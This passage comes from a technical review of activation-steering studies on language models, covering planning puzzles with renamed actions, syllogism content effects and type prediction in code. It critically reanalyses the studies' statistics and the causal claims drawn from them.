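Symbolic patching still comes closest in the paper to removing a word's ordinary meaning in the early layers, because it mixes "attack" with thirteen unrelated words. If that meaning hurt performance much between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, we might expect the patched model to do better than the unpatched one. But the researchers describe the result as a minimal loss of performance. This is only weak evidence against interference, because the extreme scales could have hurt performance enough to hide a benefit.

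### Other routes to the word

The model kept "reasonable accuracy" even when the researchers replaced every action's state with the same vector, though they give no figure. This replacement made the states of "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast" identical at the patched tokens up to the end layer, yet the model could still solve puzzles that depend on telling these actions apart. The researchers therefore compared matched with shuffled vectors.

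The model could still find the difference in many other places. The patch covered 2,000 tokens of a trace that averages about 16,000, and it left the prompt unpatched, including the rules that define each action. Patching also doesn't change the text. Whenever the model wrote "attack" after token 4,000, it computed unpatched states for the word, and those states could draw on the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of the trace.

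Models can look up such information in several ways. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models lists such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. The models found "Ann" by combining her group's position in the list, her link to "pie" and a direct pointer to her name. One of the nine, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, is the same size and family as QwQ-32B. A Mystery prompt similarly lists each action with its preconditions and effects, so the model might identify an action from its place in the list or from facts such as "harmony", even when the state at the action's name is uninformative.

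Later layers may also replace an edited value with one recovered from the context. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched a value into the position where Qwen3.6-27B had to answer a question about an earlier passage. The model has 64 layers, as many as QwQ-32B. Patches up to layer 33 did not produce the answer that matched the new value, and the effect was first detectable at layer 36. Mazaheri favors the explanation that the model works out the value again from the passage, but the experiments did not measure this directly.

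A small gain from steering could understate the interference, because the word's ordinary meaning can still affect the model through the prompt and later mentions. The roles can also act through these routes, so a small loss after subtracting the role vectors doesn't show that the model makes little use of the roles. Extending each intervention to the prompt and the whole trace would help, but it would also do more general damage.

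Another option is to block attention between chosen tokens and leave their states unedited. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) did this in *Deneb-Vritra* with Laya, a small model that chooses between answer options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model followed the name. One fine-tuned version did so on 67% of the questions. Blocking attention from each option's marker to its name in layers 14 to 17 of 28 reduced this to 16%, while accuracy with the original names stayed at 90%. In versions trained to rely on the descriptions, blocking the descriptions instead brought the rate back up to 56–58%, so the names still influenced the answers, but the descriptions normally outweighed them.

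The same approach would be difficult in a Mystery puzzle. Laya's names and descriptions are separate tokens, so Khan and colleagues could block attention to one without the other. But the same tokens carry both the association of "attack" and its use as a label, so blocking attention to them would remove both.

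## Whether the measured gains exceed chance

The steering experiments changed QwQ-32B's accuracy by at most a few points on average, which can happen by chance. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested the gains at layers 20 to 50 for significance, but published no such tests for the early-layer gains from random vectors, which are the most relevant to whether word meanings affect the model's answers. The first table gives their means, standard errors and p-values. The corrections, comparisons and sample sizes that follow are new calculations from their rounded figures.

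### Eight tests of learned vectors

For each condition, the researchers averaged the change in accuracy over the fourteen namings and divided that average by its standard error. The p-value is the probability of an average gain at least as large as the one measured if steering has no effect. The tests were one-tailed, so only a gain could be statistically significant.

| Layer | Vector | Mean gain (points) | Standard error | p |
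|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | in-naming | 1.57 | 0.84 | 0.042 |
| 20 | cross-naming | 1.79 | 0.97 | 0.044 |
| 20 | random | −0.36 | 1.08 | 0.627 |
| 30 | in-naming | 0.64 | 1.29 | 0.313 |
| 30 | cross-naming | 1.36 | 1.20 | 0.139 |
| 40 | in-naming | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.274 |
| 40 | cross-naming | 1.43 | 0.64 | 0.021 |
| 50 | in-naming | 0.36 | 1.01 | 0.365 |
| 50 | cross-naming | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.075 |

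Three of the eight learned-vector conditions have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would double these p-values, and only the one for cross-naming vectors at layer 40 would stay below the threshold, at 0.042.

Running eight tests also makes a false positive more likely. If the vectors did nothing and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00625. The smallest p-value is more than three times that. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict because it limits only the expected share of false positives among the accepted results. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.00625, the second smallest with 0.0125, the third with 0.01875, and so on up to 0.05. None of the eight passes. The three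 smallest would pass at a false discovery rate of 12% instead of 5%.

Neuroscientists learned to correct for multiple comparisons partly from a 2009 experiment on a dead salmon. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts how researchers put the fish in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" responses because the standard analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. The paper reproduces the problem with a language model that has random weights and so has learned nothing. Several measurements of the model's internals still correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05.

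Two of the three low p-values come from layer 20, where the researchers had tuned the steering strength to make the effect stable across namings. A more stable effect has a smaller standard error and therefore a lower p-value. If the tuning used the same puzzles as the final test, the layer 20 results are somewhat too favourable.

All eight average gains are positive, which is some evidence that the vectors help. It is much weaker evidence than eight independent gains would be, because all eight are measured against the same unsteered runs. If steering did nothing, each of the nine sets of runs would be equally likely to score lowest, so the unsteered runs would come last one time in nine. Eight independent gains would all be positive by chance only one time in 256.

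The subtraction experiment gives stronger evidence of a difference beyond chance. Its two gaps have two-tailed p-values of about 0.04 and 0.02, if the published margins are standard errors over fourteen namings. The second gap remains significant after correction for two tests.

### Learned against random vectors

At layer 20, both kinds of learned vector pass the uncorrected test and the random vectors do not. Kharlapenko and colleagues take this as confirmation that the gains don't come from disturbance in general, but one p-value can fall just below a threshold and another well above it without the two results differing reliably. The 95% confidence interval for the random vectors' gain runs from about −2.7 to +2.0 points, which includes both learned-vector gains.

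The relevant quantity is the difference, which for in-naming vectors is 1.57 + 0.36 = 1.93 points. If the two gains vary independently across namings, its standard error is

√(0.84² + 1.08²) ≈ 1.37,

and the one-tailed p-value is about 0.09.

Treating the two gains as independent is probably too pessimistic. Each naming's gains are measured against the same unsteered run, so an unlucky run makes both gains larger. The gains are therefore correlated, and subtracting one from the other cancels the shared luck. If the correlation is 0.5, the standard error drops to about 0.98 and the p-value to about 0.04. The difference passes an uncorrected one-tailed test if the correlation is above roughly 0.38. Kharlapenko and colleagues have the paired results needed to calculate the correlation but have not published them.

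In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) steered a model's stories towards social events. To check whether the effect exceeded chance, they matched steered and unsteered stories by random seed, used two-sided tests with a correction for testing both directions, and compared the learned direction with a random one. They disclose that the 100 seeds in the main experiment include all 30 from their pilot, so the main experiment is not an independent replication.

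A single random vector is also an unreliable control for effects this small. In one condition of *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, the average standardised effect was zero, but the estimate ranged from −0.17 to 0.18 across the five random controls, so its sign depended on which control was used.

### The best of four layers

The gains for individual namings look much larger, but each one is the best result from layers 20, 30, 40 and 50.

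| Naming | In-naming, best layer | Cross-naming, best layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1, violence and eating | +10 | +11 |
| 2, mystical terms | +5 | +5 |
| 4, mixed physical actions | +3 | +3 |
| 5, communication and navigation | −1 | +1 |
| 6, technical and elemental terms | +5 | +7 |
| 7, growth | +2 | +3 |
| 8, farming and crafts | +2 | +4 |
| 9, construction | +2 | +1 |
| 10, gardening | +9 | +5 |
| 11, law | 0 | +2 |
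| 12, communication technology | +6 | +2 |
| 13, dark mystical terms | +6 | +6 |
| 14, philosophical inquiry | +2 | +2 |
| 15, summoning | +4 | +4 |
| **Average, best layer** | **+3.9** | **+4.0** |
| **Average, all four layers** | **+0.8** | **+1.4** |

Picking the best layer for each naming raises the average in-naming gain from 0.8 to 3.9 points, but noise alone could produce a gain that large. At a typical layer, the in-naming gain has a standard deviation of about 3.8 points across namings. If steering did nothing and each layer gave an independent result with that spread, the best of the four layers would average 1.03 × 3.8 ≈ 3.9 points.

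The match is closer than the assumptions justify. Results at different layers share puzzles and a baseline, so they are correlated, and a correlation of 0.5 would lower the expected maximum to about 2.8 points. The spread of 3.8 points may also include real differences between namings, in which case the noise is smaller. The researchers believe that different namings respond best at different layers. This is possible, but testing it requires choosing each naming's layer on one set of puzzles and measuring the gain on another.

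Raj chose layers on a separate validation set, after scanning every layer and then trying nine neighbouring ones at nine strengths. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used a less strict procedure. It moved the intervention in one model from layer 50 to layer 33 because results there were better, and it acknowledges that this could introduce bias, although the layer was fixed before the main ablation experiments.

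Kharlapenko and colleagues' overview figure shows an improvement from 33% to 43%, which matches naming 1's in-naming gain at its best layer. That gain is the largest of 56 results (fourteen namings at four layers). If steering had no effect, the largest of 56 independent results with a standard deviation of 3.8 points would still be nearly 9 points on average. But naming 1 is the original Mystery vocabulary, so the researchers had a reason to feature it whatever its gain. If only the layer was chosen for its result, noise would produce a best gain of 10 points or more between 2% and 7% of the time, depending on the estimate of the noise.

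The gardening result is harder to dismiss as chance. The model went from solving about 5 of the 100 puzzles to solving about 14, so the outcome changed on at most 19 of them. The one-tailed p-value is between 0.002 and 0.03, depending on how many changed. This range does not correct for choosing the layer or singling out this naming. Steering with cross-naming vectors raised the score by 5 points on the same puzzles.

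Gardening is also one of the most coherent namings, but coherence doesn't predict the gains overall. Legal terms are coherent too, but they gained nothing from in-naming vectors, while the mixed metaphors of naming 1 gained the most. The five steered namings that each draw on a single everyday domain (gardening, law, communication technology, growth and construction) gained an average of 3.8 points with in-naming vectors, and the other nine gained 4.0. With cross-naming vectors, the averages were 2.6 and 4.8. These averages give little support to the researchers' suggestion that some semantic structures respond better to steering than others. They don't test interference, which predicts larger gains for coherent namings when early-layer noise weakens the words.

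The two kinds of vector tend to help the same namings, with a correlation of about 0.78. The correlation could reflect real differences between namings, but the shared baseline would produce some of it anyway.

### Noise in a 16,000-token answer

A model's output often varies between runs on the same prompt, even when the model always takes the most probable token. Computers round each sum they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order depends on the hardware and on how many prompts the software processes at once. In an example from Yuan, Li and colleagues' *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (2025), "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% in one run. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers differed from that word on.

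Researchers ran four models under twelve hardware and batch configurations with the common 16-bit number format BF16. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 points on a set of only 30 competition problems and 1 point on a set of 500 problems. Answer lengths for the same competition problem varied by about 9,000 tokens. Calculating in the more precise 32-bit format almost eliminated the variation.

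QwQ-32B's successful Mystery traces typically end only 5,000 to 10,000 tokens short of the length limit. If its trace lengths vary as much as the smaller model's, rounding alone could push the traces for some solvable puzzles past the limit. Kharlapenko and colleagues used vLLM, the same serving software as Yuan and colleagues. Some runs lost steering partway through, which probably adds more variation between puzzles.

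The t-tests already allow for most of the random variation within a naming, because it widens the spread between namings and so increases the standard error. Noise that favours one side is a bigger problem. The steering experiments used greedy decoding (always taking the top token). Qwen's *QwQ-32B*, the developer's page for the model, advises against this and recommends random sampling at a temperature of 0.6 "to avoid endless repetitions". If steering helped only by breaking such repetitions, testing more puzzles would make the misleading gain more statistically significant.

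A null test would measure how much accuracy varies without any intervention. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses one that compares two samples from the same unchanged model. The paper also cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. Testing across namings avoids some of that error, but every naming uses the same 100 puzzles, so the t-tests don't show how well the gains would carry over to new puzzles.

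### How many puzzles would be enough

When the same puzzles run with and without steering, only those whose outcome changes reveal which condition is better. If d is the share that changes and δ is the true gain, the number of puzzles needed is approximately

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d/δ².

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the gain with a two-tailed test at the 0.05 level. Kotawala (2026) derives a general version for paired comparisons in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*.

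Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report d. If the 3.8-point spread between namings is all noise, d is about 14%. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) compares many pairs of models and offers a rule of thumb that the variance of the difference on one question is roughly p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. Averaged over the fourteen namings, the rule gives a d of 17%. It also predicts a spread of 4.2 points between namings from chance alone, so chance could explain all of the observed spread. Steered and unsteered runs of one model may agree more often than two separate models do, which would make d smaller.

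| Share of outcomes that change | Puzzles needed to detect 2 points | Gain that 1,400 puzzles can detect |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 980 | 1.7 points |
| 10% | 1,960 | 2.4 points |
| 14% | 2,750 | 2.8 points |
| 20% | 3,920 | 3.3 points |

The experiment had 1,400 puzzle runs per condition, counting each puzzle once under every naming. At d = 14%, reliably detecting a 2-point gain would take about twice as many runs, or about 4,500 with a Bonferroni correction for eight tests. The eight learned-vector conditions averaged a gain of 1.1 points, and detecting a 1-point gain would take about 11,000 runs without the correction.

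The share of changed outcomes can matter more than the size of the gain. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), a study of video question answering, treats a 3.0-point gain as more informative than a 3.5-point gain on the same number of questions because it involved fewer changed answers. Steering can also change many outcomes for little net benefit. In a test on 512 problems in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), steering at more points in the reasoning changed more outcomes, mostly for the worse.

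These sample sizes are optimistic because they assume that runs are independent, although the same puzzles repeat across namings. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) proposes a single statistical model for comparing several conditions tested on the same questions, with the questions as random effects. With namings added as another random effect, this model would suit the experiment and allow all the layers and vector types to be tested together.

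The same limits apply to the early-layer gains. The researchers had not predicted these gains, so a two-tailed test is appropriate. If their standard error matches the 1.08 points for random vectors at layer 20, a gain at one chosen layer would have to reach about 2.3 points to be statistically significant. After a correction for testing layers 1, 5 and 10, it would have to reach about 3 points, the top of the published plot's scale.

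Repeated runs would give a more direct answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that twenty draws from a null condition are enough for a p-value below 0.05, since the smallest possible value is then 1/21. For the early layers, the researchers could run the unsteered model twenty times with random sampling at Qwen's recommended temperature, then check whether a run with random vectors beats all twenty. They report that their software completes an experiment in tens of minutes, so the extra runs would not take long.

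## Steering tests of word meaning in logic and code

Researchers have also run steering experiments on judging logical arguments and filling in missing labels in computer programs. In these tasks the model answers with one word instead of a 16,000-token plan, so rounding errors and length limits matter much less. As in Mystery puzzles, wording that should make no difference changes the answers, but the steering effects are much larger, often tens of percentage points.

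### Measuring the effect of content

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not any of them is true. For example, "All canines are cats, and all canines are dogs, so some dogs are cats" is valid. People often reject arguments like this because the conclusion is false, and they accept invalid arguments whose conclusions they believe. These errors are *content effects*, in which a problem's subject matter influences a judgement that should depend only on its form.

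Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured content effects in ten language models with 1,280 syllogisms. These cover all 64 combinations of premises in classical logic, filled in with ten sets of related nouns such as "labradors", "dogs" and "canines". Half of the conclusions are plausible (true in the real world) and half are implausible, and each half contains both valid and invalid arguments. Judging validity from the ordinary meanings of the words therefore gives the right answer for some arguments and the wrong one for others. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 384 test arguments.

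| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | plausible | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | implausible | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | plausible | 67.5% | 86.6% |
| Invalid | implausible | 98.0% | 100.0% |

The content effect (CE) is the average accuracy gap between arguments where plausibility supports the right answer and arguments where it opposes it. For direct answers,

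CE = ½[(1.000 − 0.609) + (0.980 − 0.675)] = 0.348.

Making the conclusion plausible raises the rate of "valid" answers by an average of about 35 percentage points. A model that judged only by plausibility would score 1 on this measure, and one unaffected by plausibility would score 0. A model that always answered "valid" would also score 0, so the measure is of little use without the accuracy.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the content effect of Qwen2.5-32B to 0.096. Across the ten models, the effect ranged from 0.063 to 0.418 for direct answers and from −0.006 to 0.147 with reasoning. Qwen3-32B was an exception, with an effect of about 0.06 in both conditions.

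Ordinary meanings therefore interfere with the judgements of a model of the same size and family as QwQ-32B, at least when it answers directly. How far this carries over to planning is unclear. The instruction "attack c" is neither true nor false, so it can't mislead a model in quite the same way as a false statement like "Some dogs are cats". QwQ-32B also reasons at length before it answers, and most of the bias disappeared under that condition.

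### Vectors for truth and validity

Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the models' hidden states. They gave the models a second task, judging whether single statements such as "All evergreens are pines" are true. For each task, they made a steering vector from the hidden states at the last token before the answer. The validity vector is the average before "valid" minus the average before "invalid", and the plausibility vector is the average before "true" minus the average before "false". They grouped the states by the model's answers, not by the correct answers. In the two models they examined most closely, the two vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. They also compared the validity vector with two control vectors. The similarity was 0.10 to 0.13 for a vector from judging which of two nouns is the broader category, using the same nouns as the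 syllogisms, and −0.12 to −0.17 for a vector from judging whether requests are harmless. Shared vocabulary and a choice between two answers are therefore not enough to produce the overlap.

The researchers then used the plausibility vector to steer the model's judgements of validity. They steered against its original answer, adding the vector if the answer was "invalid" and subtracting it if the answer was "valid", and counted how many answers flipped. In both this test and the reverse one, which used validity vectors to steer judgements of truth, nine of the ten models had at least one layer where more than 75% of answers flipped. In the tenth, Qwen3-4B, about half flipped.

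They don't report testing random vectors, but general disruption can't easily explain flip rates this high. Qwen2.5-32B called about 56% of the test arguments invalid when it answered directly. A disturbance that turned every answer into "valid" would flip only those 56%, and random guessing would flip 50%. To flip more than 75%, the vector has to push the answers one way when added and the other way when subtracted.

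The flips show that steering along the plausibility direction can change a validity judgement, but not that a conclusion's plausibility normally moves the hidden states in that direction. Other directions might also flip the same answers. Just before the answer, late hidden states partly represent the word that the model is about to write, and "true" and "valid" both express approval. The overlap might therefore be a general approval direction. The harmlessness control is some evidence against this, because "harmless" is also a favourable verdict. A vector from judging whether sums or spellings are correct would be a closer control.

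The effect of reasoning also shows that flip rates are a poor measure of bias. Reasoning before answering removed most of the content effect, but the plausibility vector flipped many answers in some late layers whether or not the model had reasoned first.

Differences between models fit the researchers' account better. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, each 0.1 increase in cosine similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017). But the content effect differed by 0.19 between direct answers and step-by-step reasoning, with no significant difference in similarity. The overlap between the vectors may therefore help explain why some models are more biased than others, but not why reasoning reduces the bias.

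### A vector that reduces the bias

To reduce the content effect, Bertolazzi and colleagues took the average hidden state over all the validity prompts and subtracted the average over all the truth prompts. They multiplied the resulting *task-difference vector* by 1.5 and added it at one layer while the model judged validity.

| Model | Layer | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43 | 81.62% → 82.21% | 0.348 → 0.072 |
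| Qwen3-14B | 26 | 86.54% → 96.70% | 0.213 → 0.043 |

The reported accuracy of the steered Qwen3-14B, 96.70%, is the same as the figure in the paper's main results for the unsteered model with step-by-step reasoning. An appendix gives 98.47% for that unsteered condition. The match could be a coincidence or a copying error, so the ten-point gain is uncertain.

For Qwen2.5-32B, the published figures are enough to work out where the steering helped. The reported accuracy is the plain average of the four groups in the earlier table. The content effect is the average for the two groups where plausibility agrees with validity, minus the average for the two where it conflicts. Solving for the two averages gives:

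| Plausibility and validity | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 99.0% | 85.8% |
| Conflict | 64.2% | 78.6% |

The model's accuracy fell 13 points where plausibility had been helping it and rose 14 points where plausibility had been misleading it, as expected if the vector weakens the influence of plausibility. Random errors would instead pull both rows towards 50%, which would lower the second row. The gain and the loss almost cancel, so the effect barely shows in the overall accuracy. The planning experiment can't show the same pattern because it has no comparable set of puzzles in which the replacement words help.

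The researchers chose the layer after comparing the results at all 64 layers, which tends to exaggerate the effect of steering. But the standard error of the content effect is about 0.035 for a test of this size, so chance alone is very unlikely to make the content effect fall by 0.276, even at the best layer.

How the vector works is less certain, because the two sets of prompts also differ in their instructions, their length and the answers they ask for. Adding the difference between their activations might suppress information about plausibility, or it might strengthen the signal for which task the model is doing. The researchers don't report a check of whether the steered states contain less information about plausibility.

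### When the vector supplies the answer

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, tested eight smaller models on syllogisms built from 24 logical patterns. They averaged the hidden states that led to correct answers, subtracted the average of those that led to wrong ones, and added the result at the last token of the prompt, in the third quarter of the layers. When the models answered directly, steering at a fixed strength reduced the content effect in six of the eight.

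| Model | Steering | Accuracy | Content effect (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | fixed | 58.2% → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | fixed | 88.9% → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | fixed | 85.0% → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | conditional | 77.8% → 92.6% | 17.5 → 4.0 |

These content effects are not comparable with those of Bertolazzi and colleagues. Valentino and colleagues average two gaps in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. If the gaps are absolute values, a model that always answers "valid" scores 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for a content effect of 50. A model whose answers depend only on plausibility also scores 50. The measure therefore doesn't distinguish a bias towards plausible conclusions from a tendency to give the same answer every time.

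The steering often changed a model's tendency to favor one answer. Subtracting the vector generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and adding it improved accuracy on invalid ones. For Llama 3.2 1B, the best setting subtracted the vector, even though it was supposed to point towards correct answers. Part of that model's improvement may come from correcting a tendency to answer "invalid" rather than from changing how much plausibility influences its answers.

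Fixed steering had no effect on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 2.5 3B, so the researchers made the steering direction depend on the argument. Their method, K-CAST, stores the hidden states of training arguments, each labelled valid or invalid. For a new argument, it finds the most similar stored states. If most of them are labelled valid, it subtracts the steering vector to favour the answer "valid". Otherwise, it adds the vector.

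K-CAST raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 3B by almost 15 points, but the vote is itself a judgement of validity, based on correct labels that the model doesn't have, and the steering pushes the model towards the outcome of that vote. The result shows that the hidden states contain more information about validity than the model uses in its answers. It is weaker evidence that plausibility kept the model from using that information.

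The same problem affects an approach that comes closer to removing word meanings. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each syllogism with an abstract version, such as "All A are B". They trained small networks called *Abstractors* to predict a hidden state of the abstract version from the hidden state of the ordinary one. During a second run, they mixed the predicted state into the model's middle layers at every token of the syllogism, increasing the strength from zero at the start to its maximum at the end.

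Success was measured as accuracy × (1 − bias), where bias is the gap in accuracy between arguments whose plausibility matches their validity and arguments where the two conflict. The average score of six models rose from 58 to 97 out of 100. Mistral-7B's score rose from 30 to 96, while prompting it to reason step by step raised it only to 34.

The models did better on ordinary syllogisms with steering than on abstract ones, by between 4% and 17% in English. Mistral-7B, for example, solved about 97% of the ordinary syllogisms with steering and 85% of the abstract versions. This suggests that the Abstractors do more than remove content, since removal alone should have made the two scores about equal. The training probably explains the difference, because it pulls each prediction towards abstract arguments with the same validity and away from those with opposite validity. An Abstractor can therefore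 learn to work out the answer and add it to the hidden state.

Some evidence suggests that the Abstractors also suppress content. On a general knowledge test, steering lowered accuracy more on factual subjects such as geography and history than on algebra and formal logic. This result is the closest thing to a manipulation check in these studies, although factual recall could simply be easier to disrupt.

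A separate program can handle the logic instead. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a system in which small language models translate syllogisms into formal logic and a theorem prover checks them. The system reached about 95% accuracy on most parts of a multilingual competition, with a relatively low content effect. A prover only manipulates symbols, so any remaining bias presumably enters when the language model translates the words.

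### Renaming parts of a program

In computer programs, too, researchers can change words without changing the problem. In Python and TypeScript, programmers can label a variable with its *type*, the kind of value it holds, such as text or a whole number. A model can predict a missing label from how the program uses the variable or guess it from the name, since a variable called "n" is usually a whole number.

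Lucchetti and Guha (2024), in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, started with real programs for which a model predicted the right type. They renamed variables, renamed types or removed other labels until the prediction was wrong. None of these edits changes what the program does. In one 70-line example, after they renamed the variable "config" to "__tmp0", the model predicted "Repository" instead of "dict", Python's type for a lookup table.

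Their steering vector is the average difference between the hidden states for the original and edited programs, at the last token before the prediction. They added it at five adjacent middle layers and tested it on programs they had not used to compute it. The models, StarCoderBase-1B and StarCoderBase-7B, date from 2023 and are small by current standards. Each cell below gives the share of wrong predictions that the steering vector corrected, then the share that a random vector corrected.

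| Edit | Language | 1B model: learned, random | 7B model: learned, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types renamed | Python | 90%, 10% | 84%, 7% |
| Types renamed | TypeScript | 75%, 11% | 69%, 7% |
| Labels removed | Python | 48%, 20% | 49%, 11% |
| Labels removed | TypeScript | 41%, 31% | 39%, 18% |
| Variables renamed | Python | 24%, 17% | 20%, 11% |
| Variables renamed | TypeScript | 29%, 26% | 26%, 9% |

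Lucchetti and Guha conclude that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, and that the edits prevent it from activating while the steering vector reactivates it. The results for renamed types support this well. The vector corrected nine in ten errors in Python, and a vector computed from TypeScript programs corrected 85% of them, so the effect doesn't depend on the details of one language.

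For renamed variables, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the comparison with a random vector. In TypeScript, the smaller model had failed on all 539 test programs. The learned vector corrected 29% of these errors and a random vector corrected 26%, a difference well within chance. In Python, the difference was 7 points, or about three standard errors, so it is probably real, though small. In the larger model, the learned vector corrected a slightly smaller share of the TypeScript errors, but the evidence for its effect is much stronger because the random vector corrected only 9%.

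Random vectors can appear to help here because the model got every test program wrong. Disturbing its activations can correct some of these predictions by luck, with no correct predictions to lose. Mystery puzzles have a milder form of this problem, since QwQ-32B fails most of them. A fairer programming test would include edited programs that the model still gets right.

The paper does not state whether the random vectors were as long as the learned ones. If they were shorter, the control was too weak, and the learned vectors' advantage comes partly from their greater length.

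The results with variables were poor, possibly because a single vector can't replace what the names contributed. "Config" suggests a lookup table and "n" suggests a number, but averaging over hundreds of programs cancels such differences. Renaming types, by contrast, may cause a similar error in many programs, which one vector can correct.

The published version of the paper points to another reason. Lucchetti and Guha (2025) tested five models and found that steering corrected fewer errors where more of the wrong types still passed the type checker (r = −0.69 across 70 combinations of model, language and edit). Many of the types that passed were vaguer labels, such as "any". Steering seems to restore a usable prediction more easily than the exact label the programmer chose.

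Renaming "config" to "__tmp0" resembles a Mystery naming with random strings, while renaming it to "count" would be closer to "attack", since "count" suggests the wrong type.

### The same layer at different tokens

In these experiments, steering had little or no effect in the early layers and worked best in the middle or late ones. Bertolazzi and colleagues could flip nearly every validity judgement with the validity vector in late layers, but almost none in early ones. In the planning experiment, however, random vectors raised accuracy at layers up to 10. These results don't conflict, because Kharlapenko and colleagues steered the replacement words, while Bertolazzi and colleagues, like Lucchetti and Guha, steered the last token before the answer.

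The last token is the same in every prompt for a given task. In the programming task, it is a marker that tells the model to fill in the gap. Before the first layer, its vector is therefore the same, or nearly the same, whatever the rest of the prompt contains. If that vector is e, the steering vector at that point is

v = (average h before one answer) − (average h before the other) = e − e = 0.

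The length of a concept vector taken at this token grows only as the layers bring in information from earlier tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues added each vector at its natural length, so they added very little in the first few layers. The lack of an effect there follows from the choice of token and is not evidence that early layers ignore word meanings.

| Steered token | Early layers contain | Later layers contain |
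|---|---|---|
| The word itself | which word it is, and perhaps its associations | the word in context, including any role the text gives it |
| The last token before the answer | the end of the prompt, the same in every item | information gathered from the whole prompt, then the coming answer |

Steering a word's own tokens in early layers tests whether the answer depends on how the model interprets that word. It intervenes near the point where the meaning enters the computation, but it can't show which later step goes wrong, and it disturbs everything else the state represents about the word. Steering the last token in late layers tests whether a particular signal can change the decision. Because this bypasses the reading of the words, it can't show that the words normally produce that signal. Maraia and colleagues' method falls between the two, because it alters every token of the syllogism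 with the same predicted vector, but only in the middle layers.

A long plan has no single last token before the answer, because each token in the reasoning trace is the last one when the model chooses the next. The closest equivalent to the syllogism experiments would be to steer QwQ-32B whenever it is about to name its next action. Adding a vector for the violent sense of "attack" at those points could show whether that meaning can influence the model's choice between "attack" and "feast".

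Researchers could also try the early-layer method on syllogisms, where word meaning is already known to have a large effect. They would add random vectors to the nouns' tokens in about the first ten layers. If this weakened the words' ordinary meanings, accuracy should rise on syllogisms where plausibility conflicts with validity and fall on those where the two agree. If the vectors damaged the model generally, accuracy would fall in both groups. If noise helped generally, accuracy would rise in both, provided the model had room to improve. None of the syllogism studies described here ran this test.

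## What theory says a steering effect can establish

Even if early-layer steering had raised QwQ-32B's accuracy by ten points, that alone would not have shown that word meanings caused the gain. Causal inference theory covers how far an experiment supports a claim about causes, and researchers have begun to apply it to the internals of language models.

### Three levels of claim

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort claims about a model's internals into three levels, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An association claim is that two things vary together. An intervention claim is that changing one thing changes another on average over a set of prompts. A counterfactual claim is that, for a single prompt, the output would have been different if an internal state had been different. Evidence at one level does not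 by itself support a claim at a higher level.

| Level | The evidence would support | It would not support |
|---|---|---|
| Association | A classifier can tell from the layer-5 state at "attack" that the word is violent. | The model uses the violent meaning when it plans. |
| Intervention | Mixing random vectors into the replacement words at layer 5 raises average accuracy on these puzzles. | The words' ordinary meanings lower accuracy. |
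| Counterfactual | On this puzzle, this vector at layer 5 would have turned a failure into a success. | On this puzzle, the model would have succeeded if "attack" had no violent meaning. |

Kharlapenko and colleagues' conclusion about interference is on the same level as their evidence, since both concern the average effect of a change. But they changed vectors, and their conclusion is about meanings. Joshi and colleagues call this an *identification gap*, in which the evidence fits several explanations.

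Gaps between claims and evidence seem to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals, and in roughly half, the wording could suggest more than the evidence supported. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely.

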